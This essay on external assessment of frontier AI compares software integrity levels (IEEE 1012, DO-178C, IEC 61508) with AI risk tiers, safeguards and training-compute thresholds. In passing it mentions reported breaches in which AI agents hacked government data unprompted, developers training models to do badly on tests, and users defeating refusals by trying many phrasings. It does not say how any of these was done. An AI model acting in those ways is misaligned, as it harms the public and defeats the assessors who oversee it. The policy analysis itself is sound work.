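# Scaling the depth of external frontier AI assessment to risk tiers, as software integrity levels do

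## How software integrity levels decide what must be checked

A software integrity level is a grade that engineers give a piece of software based on how much depends on it working correctly. The grade determines how much checking the software must undergo. A routine that sets a drug dose needs far more checking than one that dims a screen, and whoever checks the dosing routine must record the work so that others can review it. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices all use some version of this idea, though the names and the boundaries between levels differ.

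A program of any size can meet more combinations of inputs, timings and hardware faults than engineers could test, so they have to limit what they check. The *Standard for Software Verification and Validation* (IEEE, 2005), usually known as IEEE 1012 and published by a professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, therefore treats checking as a trade-off. Each project has limited time and can examine only a finite set of conditions, so engineers must decide what counts as a reasonable body of evidence. Choosing an integrity level is one of the basic steps in that decision.

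### Verification, validation and independence

Verification checks whether each product of development (a requirements document, a design, a body of code) conforms to its requirements. Validation checks whether the software meets its users' needs and solves the right problem. If a drug pump's code matches its specification exactly, but the specification contains the wrong formula for body weight, the code passes verification and the pump still fails validation. IEEE recommends that verification and validation (V&V) run alongside development, so that developers learn of mistakes before building much on them.

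Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is V&V by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in building the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools or at least test any tools they share with the developer for errors that could hide errors in the software. Managerial independence means the checkers choose which parts to examine, how and when, and can report to programme managers without the developer's approval. Financial independence means someone other than the developer controls the budget, so the developer cannot cut off funding for an unwelcome inquiry.

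Real arrangements often have only some kinds of independence, and IEEE describes five common forms. Classical IV&V has all three kinds. In modified IV&V, the checkers report to the main contractor, which also does some or all of the development, so they have less managerial independence. In integrated IV&V, the checkers work alongside the developers to give quick feedback, but this makes their view of the software somewhat less fresh. Internal IV&V uses the developer's own staff, preferably people who did not work on the product, and is weaker on all three kinds of independence. Embedded V&V is weaker still, and mostly confirms that the developers are following their own procedures.

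IEEE associates classical IV&V with the highest integrity level and modified IV&V with the level below it, but only as guidance. IEEE 1012 does not specify which organisation performs the tasks, and its annex on independence is not binding. Where a level 4 project must have classical IV&V, the requirement usually comes from a regulator or another standard. The integrity level therefore determines which tasks are required much more firmly than who performs them.

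### Four levels and their compulsory tasks

The first edition of the standard, from 1986, divided software into critical and noncritical, and set minimum tasks only for critical software. The 2004 edition, published in 2005, has four integrity levels. IEEE (2012) extended the standard to whole systems, with separate clauses for systems, software and hardware. The current edition (IEEE, 2025), approved in November 2024 and published in August 2025, includes all three in its title. The core of the scheme has survived, as one of the purposes IEEE lists for this edition is still to identify the minimum tasks for four integrity levels. The 2004 edition shows most plainly how the scheme works because it covers only software.

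The standard is voluntary, but it gains force when a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator accepts it as a way to meet the regulator's rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software*, a guide revised in 2013, endorses the 2004 edition, with clarifications and exceptions, as a way to meet the commission's rules for safety systems in nuclear power plants.

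The four levels depend on how bad the consequences of a failure would be and whether anything could reduce them. Each level requires a minimum set of tasks, and the set grows as the levels rise. The right-hand column below lists some of the tasks that the 2004 edition adds at each level.

| Level | If the software fails | Mitigation | Tasks that first become compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible consequences | Not required | Criticality analysis; evaluation of requirements and design; integration and system testing |
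| 2 | Minor consequences | Complete mitigation possible | Traceability analysis; interface analysis; evaluation of source code; component testing; acceptance testing |
| 3 | Serious consequences, such as permanent injury or major damage to the system | Partial to complete mitigation possible | Hazard, security and risk analysis; audit of the installed configuration; evaluation of operating procedures |
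| 4 | Grave consequences, such as loss of life or of the system | No mitigation possible | Contract verification; analysis of how requirements are divided among hardware, software and users |

Traceability analysis follows each requirement from its source document into the design, code and tests, and back again, to make sure that no requirement has been lost and nothing extra has been added. Hazard analysis identifies how the system could do harm, rates how severe and how probable each hazard is, and proposes a remedy. Contract verification checks that the contract and the system requirements meet the users' needs and state how the customer will decide whether to accept the product.

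IEEE assigns tasks to stages of a product's life, and the same task can recur at many stages. A team with level 3 or level 4 software must carry out or update the hazard analysis at eight of them, from the first concept through testing and installation to maintenance. At levels 1 and 2, hazard analysis is never compulsory. Omitting it is sensible if the level is right, but hazard analysis is also one way a team might discover that the level is wrong. Teams that omit it must rely on criticality analysis, the task that assigns levels, to catch such errors, which is presumably why criticality analysis is compulsory at all four levels.

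Teams can go beyond the minimum by choosing from IEEE's list of optional tasks, which includes simulation analysis, an independent risk assessment and a review of the disaster recovery plan, or by adding tasks of their own. Doing less than the minimum is harder. A team may adapt tasks if, for example, automatic code generation has removed the development step they would have examined, but it must record any waiver from the standard in its V&V plan.

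Two projects could perform the same tasks and still differ greatly in how much they found out. IEEE therefore also requires the intensity and rigour of each task to match the integrity level. Greater intensity means covering more of the normal and abnormal conditions in which the system might operate, and greater rigour means using more formal techniques and records. In the standard's example of hazard analysis, analysts at level 4 might consider failures module by module and document their work formally, while at level 3 they may consider only significant software failures and write them up informally during a design review.

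The rule matters most at the top of the scale, since the list of tasks grows little between levels 3 and 4. The two levels differ mostly in how deeply the same work is done and in any independence a regulator demands. The rule is also the least precise part of the scheme. IEEE gives the hazard analysis as an example but provides no scale for measuring rigour, so two competent teams could read "commensurate" differently and both claim to conform.

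### How software gets its level

The V&V team assigns levels through criticality analysis. It first checks whether the developer has already assigned levels to the parts of the system, which may be single requirements, functions, modules or whole subsystems. It verifies that those levels are correct and supplies any that are missing. Then it raises any part that can influence a higher-level part to that higher level. Some parts get no level because their failure would not affect the system's operation.

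A compiler or code generator takes the integrity level of the software it translates or produces, since a fault in the tool can introduce a fault into that software. Reused software gets a level based on its use in the new system. The whole software system takes the highest level of any of its parts.

Levels can change, so the team must review them throughout development. The 2004 edition requires criticality analysis at the concept, requirements, design, implementation and maintenance stages. Whenever someone proposes a change to the software, the V&V managers must determine how it affects the levels, and add or deepen tasks if a level has risen.

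IEEE also recommends that the acquirer (the customer), the supplier, the developer, and independent authorities such as a regulator agree to a project's integrity levels. The standard uses "should" here, which marks a recommendation, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. A project can therefore conform without a regulator's consent to its levels, provided it has documented the basis for them.

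Developers can legitimately lower a component's integrity level by making the software less dangerous. Features of the design, code or operating procedures can raise or lower the level, and the V&V team may recommend changes that would reduce it. This gives developers a reason to confine a dangerous function to a small, well-separated component, because the heaviest checking then applies to less code.

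The four-level scheme above is only an example. IEEE allows a project to use another scheme, as long as the project maps it onto the four lists of minimum tasks and documents the mapping. Annex B of the standard contains one alternative, which uses likelihood instead of mitigation. It grades how often operating states that contribute to the error occur, because a software fault is in the code from the start, rather than developing through wear, and does damage when the system enters a state that triggers it.

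| Consequence | Reasonable | Probable | Occasional | Infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (such as loss of life) | 4 | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 |
| Critical (such as major, permanent injury) | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 | 2 or 1 |
| Marginal (such as severe injury or illness) | 3 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 |
| Negligible (such as minor injury) | 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the sixteen cells contain two levels, and the project team chooses between them based on the application and the steps taken to reduce the risk. But software whose failure could kill is always at least level 3, however rare the state that triggers the failure, so it always requires hazard analysis. Software whose failure would only be a nuisance is level 2 at most, even if the failure is frequent.

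### A worked example

Take an imaginary infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its program has four components.

The dose controller drives the motor. If the motor runs too fast, it can kill the patient before anyone notices, and this pump has no other safeguard, so the controller is at level 4. The alarm monitor checks for a blocked line. A missed blockage could cause permanent injury, but a nurse on a round may catch it, and that partial mitigation puts the monitor at level 3. The history log stores past infusions. If it fails, staff can rebuild the record from the patient's chart, so the log is at level 2. The screen dimmer is at level 1.

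For the dimmer, the V&V team confirms the level, evaluates the requirements and the design, and tests the dimmer together with the rest of the program. The team doesn't have to read the dimmer's source code or test it in isolation. For the history log, the team must do both, trace each requirement through to the code, and examine the log's interfaces with the other components. For the alarm monitor, the team must also analyze hazards, security and risks, and repeat these analyses at successive stages, though it can limit the hazard analysis to significant failures and record it informally.

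The team runs the same analyses on the dose controller in greater depth, down to the failure of single modules, and keeps formal records. It must also examine how the developer has divided dosing among the hardware, the software and the nurse, and whether the contract for the pump sets the right requirements. If the regulator requires classical IV&V, an outside organisation does all this with a budget that the manufacturer does not control.

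The pump's software as a whole is at level 4 because one of its components is. That overall level governs the planning of work on the whole, such as the system tests. The dimmer keeps its own lower level, because the V&V plan has to show each component's level where levels differ within a program.

Suppose the team repeats its criticality analysis during the design stage and finds that the history log shares memory with the dose controller, so a fault in the log could overwrite the dose. Because the log can now affect a level 4 component, it moves to level 4 too. The manufacturer can either do the extra work that level 4 requires or redesign the program so that the log cannot access the controller's memory, which returns the log to level 2.

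The controller is harder to classify if the manufacturer instead adds a mechanical limiter that caps the flow whatever the software does. The controller's failure could still threaten a life, but mitigation is now possible, and the example scheme doesn't cover that combination. Level 4 combines grave consequences with no mitigation, while level 3 combines merely serious consequences with some mitigation. Level 3 seems the natural reading if the limiter is reliable, but someone has to make that judgement, and the manufacturer has a financial interest in the answer.

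### Levels in aviation and industrial control

IEEE 1012 is one of several integrity-level schemes. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) has a part on defining integrity levels and on the requirements for achieving them, but it leaves the choice of levels to industries and professional bodies. Engineers dispute whether such levels deliver the intended safety, and the schemes differ in design.

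Aircraft makers work to DO-178C, a standard for airborne software with five design assurance levels, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft system sets the level before DO-178C is applied. DO-178C then sets objectives for each level, and an applicant should satisfy all of them under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, counts the objectives as follows.

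| Level | Failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but requires independence for twelve more. As with levels 3 and 4 of IEEE 1012, the list of things to check is nearly complete one level below the top, and the last step changes how they are checked. Unlike IEEE 1012, DO-178C specifies within each level which objectives require independence, but the independence it requires is weaker. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that an objective is met "with independence" when the person who verifies an item is not the person who produced it. A close colleague could therefore qualify, which would fall well short of classical IV&V.

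IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems across industry and has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A SIL applies primarily to a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank climbs too high, and sets a target failure rate. A function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in a hundred thousand hours at SIL 1, and less than once in a hundred million hours at SIL 4. Nobody can show by testing that a complex program meets such rates, so for software IEC 61508 instead lists development and checking techniques, which it recommends more strongly as the SIL rises. It also requires more independence in the safety assessment at higher levels. An independent person can suffice at SIL 1, but SIL 4 calls for an independent organisation.

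Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini series. They are software too, and people outside the companies that develop them already check some of them. This external assessment can examine a model, an AI system or its developer. It includes external evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and audits, which check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Lawmakers and developers now sort these models into classes by expected danger. It is an open question whether a model's class can determine what external assessors must do, as an integrity level does for a V&V team.

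## What a risk tier must do to work as an integrity level

IEEE-USA, which represents IEEE's members in the United States, has argued since 2022 that integrity levels could serve as risk tiers for AI. In its *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), it asked NIST, the US standards agency then drafting the framework, to match the intensity of risk management to a system's effect on people, with the highest level for systems that affect life, well-being or liberty. It recommended IEEE 1012 as a standard that specifies when the public needs more intensive V&V, including independent V&V. This description slightly overstates the standard, which links levels to independence only as guidance.

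IEEE-USA (2023) followed with a report on what regulators could take from IEEE 1012, and an article in IEEE Spectrum made a similar case. According to Sumability's summary of the article, *New IEEE Standard Outlines Risk-Based Approach for AI Regulation*, policymakers could adapt the standard's grid of consequence and likelihood, attach legal requirements to each tier, and require independent review of high-risk systems.

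All these proposals come from within the organisation that publishes the standard. A regulator could easily copy the four levels, but the new tiers would be of little use unless they shared the properties that let integrity levels direct a V&V team's work.

### Seven conditions

A risk tier can set the depth of external assessment if it meets the seven conditions below. No standard lists them together. They are derived here from provisions of IEEE 1012, except for the fourth, which comes from IEEE (2013), an edition of ISO/IEC 15026-3, the international standard on defining integrity levels.

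| Condition | Provision it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone can assign the tier from facts available before the assessment | Criticality analysis starts at the concept stage, before there is any code to test |
| 2. The tier tracks how bad a failure would be | The levels run from negligible to grave consequences |
| 3. The tier points to a fixed list of minimum tasks | Each level has tasks that the team "shall" perform |
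| 4. The tasks added at a higher tier add confidence about the failure in question | Whoever defines a level must justify that meeting its requirements is enough (ISO/IEC 15026-3) |
| 5. Someone besides the developer agrees to the tier | Levels "should" result from agreement among the acquirer, supplier, developer and independent authorities |
| 6. The tier changes when the object changes | The team must continually review the levels |
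| 7. The tier passes by rule between a whole and its parts | The whole takes the highest level of any part, and a code-generating tool takes the level of the code it affects |

A model's risk tier must be set before assessors measure its danger, because the tier determines how deeply they should assess it. Software teams set an initial integrity level from early documents and correct it later. AI regulators have no settled equivalent. SCSP, a US policy organisation, found no widely accepted way to identify whether an AI development or use is of high consequence before regulators act on it.

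A tier must reflect a model's potential consequences because assessors' time is scarce. If tiers were based on company size, for example, assessors would examine a large firm's harmless model before a small firm's dangerous one. Each tier also needs a fixed list of assessment tasks. Otherwise, one developer could get an afternoon of interviews and another in the same tier three months of testing, and both could claim that outsiders had assessed them. For external assessment, the list would have to state how much access and time each task needs, since these limit what an assessor can find.

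The condition about confidence is the easiest to overlook. In ISO/IEC 15026-3, an integrity level is a claim that limits some property of a system, such as how often it fails, and states where the claim applies and how much uncertainty is acceptable. The people who define the level must explain why its requirements are enough to establish the claim within that uncertainty. Suppose a regulator creates a high tier for models that might help someone make a biological weapon, and adds a thorough audit of bias in hiring advice. The audit makes assessment in that tier deeper, but it provides no more evidence about whether a model could help make a weapon.

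The condition about outside agreement is stricter than IEEE 1012's recommendation because a lower tier would save a developer money and time. The question of who judges the level of risk already arises in AI law. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the EU AI Act's open-ended requirements for high-risk systems make the provider responsible for that judgment.

ISO/IEC 15026-3 has separate clauses for changes to the system, newly known risks and changed requirements. The separation matters for AI because a user may discover a dangerous ability in a model that has not changed since its release. A tier should therefore change when knowledge of the model changes, as well as when the model itself does.

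IEEE 1012 derives a system's integrity level from its parts, while ISO/IEC 15026-3 starts with the system's level and derives levels for its parts, including outside services the system depends on. Rules for AI need to work in both directions. A dangerous model should raise the tier of a product built on it, and a product with a critical job should raise the demands on the model inside it. If either rule were missing, a developer could lower a tier just by redrawing the boundary of what is assessed.

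### Whether higher levels make software safer

Software engineers disagree about how well integrity levels work, so a regulator can't assume that the idea is proven in other fields. Redmill complained in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that standards derive the levels in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily. Buyers increasingly expected suppliers to show that they used the levels, and suppliers often applied them inconsistently or where they weren't appropriate. AI risk tiers could have the same problems, because "high risk" under one law may not mean the same thing under another law or a developer's own policy.

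Redmill mainly criticises how integrity levels are explained and used, which a better standard could improve. It is harder to show that the extra work at higher levels produces more reliable software. Hecht, Hecht and colleagues (1994) studied this question for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute in *Verification and Validation Guidelines for High Integrity Systems*. They found no generally applicable data connecting the verification method, or the resources spent on it, with the reliability of the finished product. They also concluded that verification and validation has no natural end point. Any limited list of tasks therefore rests on experience, judgement or what the project can afford.

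That study is more than thirty years old, and a lack of data doesn't show that deeper checking is useless. Hecht and colleagues themselves developed a risk-based classification for nuclear systems. They valued such schemes because engineers can make V&V proportional to the class and use experience of real failures to revise the requirements.

Even failure rates by level would be hard to interpret. Hecht and colleagues advised engineers to keep the safety-critical part of a system extremely simple and well isolated. If level 4 software failed less often than level 2 software, the cause might be its simplicity rather than the extra checks. Level 4 software might also fail more often because its task is harder.

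Numbers can also create false confidence. *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements* (Abrahamsen and Røed, 2010) warns that an assigned probability can hide uncertainty in the knowledge behind it, leaving engineers open to surprises. This problem is worse for frontier models, which have a short history and change quickly.

The weak evidence matters most for the condition that added tasks must add confidence. IEEE 1012 shows that a profession can agree on a task list and use it for decades without settling how much each task contributes. A regulator who adapts the idea for AI should at least name the failure that each task added at a higher tier could reveal. The regulator could also test the tasks, for instance by giving assessors a model with a hidden ability known only to the organisers and recording whether the deeper assessment finds it more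 often than the shallow one.

Some tasks will need to be redesigned rather than copied. More intensive checks cover abnormal conditions, which for an AI system would include inputs unlike its training data. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) connects the need for tests on such inputs with safety integrity levels. IEEE-USA's *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a position adopted by its board, calls for ways to identify features of AI systems that could cause existing test and certification methods to mislead decision makers.

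### A general-purpose model has no fixed job

An integrity level applies to a component with a known job in a known system. The dose controller in the infusion pump was at level 4 because it could kill a patient, but much the same code might be at level 1 in a garden sprinkler. IEEE acknowledges that the characteristics that determine a level vary with the intended application. A general-purpose model has no single intended application from which to determine its level.

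Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of this objection in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They argue that findings by these organisations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria, should apply to a defined service or decision process rather than a developer or model family. In their example, the same model screens job applicants in one place and drafts emails in another, and only the screening may need an independent evaluation. They also say that a finding shouldn't transfer automatically to a new workflow, group of users or country, because a system's risk and performance can change with its setting.

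Much of AI regulation and standards work also focuses on a system's intended use. The Carnegie Endowment describes requirements for systems intended for high-risk contexts, such as medical devices or education. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) notes that phrases in the EU AI Act such as "sufficient robustness" have to be interpreted through specific use cases. BSI, the British standards body, describes a planned document on verification and validation for AI that also considers intended use.

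One reply is that the worst credible use can stand in for the missing job. The worst credible use is the most harmful thing that someone with realistic skill and resources could do with the model. Engineers already think partly this way. ISO/IEC 15026-3 includes attacks by malicious people, as well as operation by ordinary users, among the influences on a system.

A difference between models and other reused software strengthens the reply. When an engineer puts a general-purpose code library into a pump, the pump's V&V team can grade the library for that use. No V&V team does this for a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, so if assessment waits for a defined deployment, nobody is responsible for checking that use in advance. Someone therefore has to examine the model itself.

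A travel company might use a model to translate hotel descriptions, while a security firm uses the same model for vulnerability research, the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. If the model were graded by its job, it would be at level 1 or 2 for the travel company, because a bad translation might annoy a guest. It would be at a higher level for the security firm, because a missed flaw could leave a client exposed.

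If the model were graded by its worst credible use, it would go into the top tier, whichever customer its developer had in mind. A travel company may have only a modest use for it, but an attacker might use the same ability to find a flaw in a hospital's network and disable equipment that keeps patients alive. Assessors would therefore test how well the model can find and exploit flaws, and would need to try hard to bring out its full ability.

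But knowing the model's worst credible use reveals almost nothing about its risks in translation. Suppose a clinic starts using the model to translate instructions for taking medicines. An error could kill someone without any attacker, and none of the tests of hacking ability would detect it. The clinic would be falsely reassured if it treated the top tier as a judgement of the whole model, but the assessment would never end if the tier required testing everything deeply.

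The reply therefore works for one kind of harm at a time. A model could have a top tier for cyberattacks and a lower one for some other misuse, while the clinic's translation service would have its own tier based on its job. ISO/IEC 15026-3 similarly allows different interfaces of one system to have different integrity levels. IEEE-USA's documents also contain both ideas. In 2022 it asked for bespoke evaluation of general-purpose systems, which have to handle unpredictable inputs, and in 2023 its board wanted any potentially harmful system vetted "regardless of its use context".

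Much depends on what counts as "credible". Almost any capable model could contribute something to a grave crime, and if any contribution counted, every frontier model would land in the top tier and the tiers would no longer distinguish between them. A sensible test would measure how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do with a search engine, existing tools and other available models. That depends on the model's abilities, which assessors may not know until they have tested it. Basing the tier on worst credible use can therefore satisfy the condition about consequences but make it harder to satisfy the condition that the tier be set before the assessment.

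The word "use" is also slightly too narrow. Kalkar and colleagues cite a series of 2026 breaches in which AI agents hacked into government data and swarmed into external repositories. A tier for this hazard would have to cover harmful actions that no user requested.

### Tiers before and after safeguards

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and security for the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A tier can describe either what the model could do without safeguards or the risk that remains with them in place. The vulnerability-research model might be able to write working attacks but refuse nearly every request to do so. It would then be in the top tier without safeguards and perhaps in a middle tier with them.

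What assessors must check depends on whether the tier is set before or after safeguards are taken into account. Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, matters in both cases, but a tier set after safeguards also depends on how well those safeguards hold.

| | Tier before safeguards | Tier after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What could the model do with its protection removed? | What harm could someone still cause with the protection in place? |
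| Main tests | Dangerous capabilities, with strong elicitation | Attempts to defeat refusals, filters and security, and the capabilities behind them |
| Access needed | A version without refusals or filters | The deployed product and details of its safeguards, with permission to attack them |
| Reasons to revise it | Further training, new tools, better elicitation | All of these, and any changed filter, new way round the refusals, or theft of the weights |

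Assigning a tier after accounting for safeguards has precedent in IEEE 1012, where mitigation can lower an integrity level. It also gives developers a reason to build better safeguards, and it better reflects the danger the public faces, at least while the safeguards work.

A safeguard can fail, however. Hecht and colleagues found that in at least one setting, a leading cause of serious failures was software that engineers had added to make systems more dependable by managing redundancy and tolerating faults. ISO/IEC 15026-3 accordingly treats the reliability of a mitigating component as something to establish, including whether the system calls on it when needed. If only a filter prevents an attacker from causing grave harm, assessors should examine it as deeply as they would have examined the unprotected model.

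The infusion pump's mechanical limiter is easier to credit as mitigation than a model's refusal training. The limiter is separate from the pump's software, and a technician can measure whether it caps the flow. Refusal training alters the same model that has the dangerous ability, and users can try thousands of phrasings until one works. Lowering the tier because the model refuses would also remove some of the tests that could show the refusals are weak.

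It is better to set the depth of external assessment by the model's tier before safeguards, and to include tests of the safeguards among that tier's minimum tasks. Good safeguards could still count in favour of releasing the model, but they would not reduce the scrutiny on which that decision rests. A developer could still earn a lower tier by making a model that lacks the dangerous ability, for example by leaving the relevant material out of its training data, provided that assessors confirm the ability is absent.

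This approach also handles different versions of one model. Suppose the developer gives the security firm a version that refuses fewer requests, so that its staff can do their work, and gives the public a stricter one. Both have the same tier before safeguards. If their underlying ability is the same, assessors could use one set of capability tests for both, then test each version's safeguards separately. For the security firm's version, they would also need to check who has access and how the firm keeps others out.

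## Training-compute thresholds

Several laws identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Any model trained with more operations than the legal threshold goes into the higher tier. Compute bears on the first two of the seven conditions, which are whether someone can assign the tier before the assessment and whether the tier tracks how bad a failure would be. The other five depend on the rules that legislators attach to the threshold.

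### Estimating a model's training compute

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are mostly additions and multiplications. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

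For a language model, the usual estimate needs only two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

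Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 95,000 weeks on a single A100 at full speed. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. To reach the higher threshold, the same model would have to train on about 83 trillion tokens.

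People can still disagree about what to count. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token uses only some of the parameters. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters for each token, counting only those would cut the estimate to 1.8 × 10^24, below the EU line. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticizes the rules for not specifying which count to use, and recommends counting all the parameters.

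Another dispute is whether to count the compute used in post-training, which follows the main training run ("pre-training") and includes work such as fine-tuning the model to follow instructions. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. A recital in the EU AI Act instead suggests counting the compute used for everything done to improve the model before deployment, including generating synthetic training data. The choice made little difference when post-training used so little compute, but post-training has since grown quickly.

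### What regulators can know in advance

The best argument for compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because a large training run can take tens of thousands of chips and companies plan it carefully. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges, basing scrutiny on capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even deployed it.

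Heim and Koessler also describe several practical advantages of compute thresholds. Training compute costs little to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test, but cutting training compute to stay below a threshold usually produces a weaker model. The thresholds also spare small firms, because they estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, not including staff or experiments.

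Compute therefore meets the first condition well, because a regulator can work from the plan for a training run before the model exists, much as a software team works from early documents.

However, outsiders know less about a model's training compute than its developer does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, often has to infer compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model that took 7.9 × 10^24, and so wrongly put it above the EU threshold. A regulator therefore has to require developers to report their figures, and should check them against records from whoever owns the chips. That check is harder if a developer spreads training across hardware with many owners, and Hooker thinks such training may be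 impossible to trace.

### How closely compute tracks danger

The link between compute and danger has three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Researchers have measured the first step in "scaling laws", which describe how loss falls as compute rises. The later steps are less regular, since an ability can appear suddenly and the danger also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

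Hooker doubts that even this crude relationship will last. She points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because estimates of training compute depend on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as many tokens as a 176-billion-parameter one uses the same training compute. But the relationship is weakened by other improvements Hooker lists, including cleaner data and access to tools, which need little or no extra training compute.

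She also objects that compute doesn't reflect safety training, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests gets the same tier as one that wasn't. That would be a serious flaw in a measure of the risk to the public, but it matters less for deciding how deeply to assess a model, because that depth should depend on what the model could do without its safeguards.

Computation at the time of use is a bigger problem. A model may reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best, and a training-compute threshold counts none of this. According to Heim and Koessler, improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the low end of that range, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU line, would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the line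 about ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind.

A more capable model does not always take more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, though it performed better on many useful tasks. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods for models that reason at length then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of the new post-training makes $20 million of pre-training as useful as $200 million was before. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and applied these methods to a smaller model.

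Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the GPT-4 era, defended thresholds by arguing that frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 is probably an exception. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that low-precision estimate is roughly right, GPT-5 probably fell below the US states' line of 10^26 FLOP, even though it was state of the art on release.

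The exception may not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from a hundredth of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and further growth would then require much larger budgets. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It also noted that a large model can generate training data for a small one, which makes it unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small model's total.

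Narrow models can also be dangerous at low compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker found that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, had already used six times that much compute without seeming much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools, which need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a general threshold at that level would miss these tools.

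Training compute also doesn't reflect how a model is used. A travel company and a clinic that translate text with the same model get the same figure, though only the clinic's errors could kill someone. Compute doesn't help distinguish between kinds of misuse either, because a single total can't put a model in a high tier for cyberattacks and a low one for biology. It satisfies the condition about consequences only loosely, in that models far below the frontier are less likely to do grave and widespread harm than frontier models.

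### Falling compute requirements

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models below it each year. Estimates of how quickly the required compute falls vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about six. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with dangers from AI, finds 16 to 60 times a year and contrasts this with the standard estimate of about three, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024.

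These estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. MIRI studied models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and tracked the least compute with which any model had reached each level of capability. The median trend across levels was 16-fold progress a year, while an average with subjective weights was 60-fold. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers prepared them for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it was. MIRI expected about 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

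The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that ten years of progress might have reduced the compute needed for very small runs by only a factor of 20, compared with the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. At 2023 compute levels, most of the gain came from one design change, the move to the transformer architecture that today's language models use. If progress comes in such jumps, the average past rate is a poor guide to the next few years.

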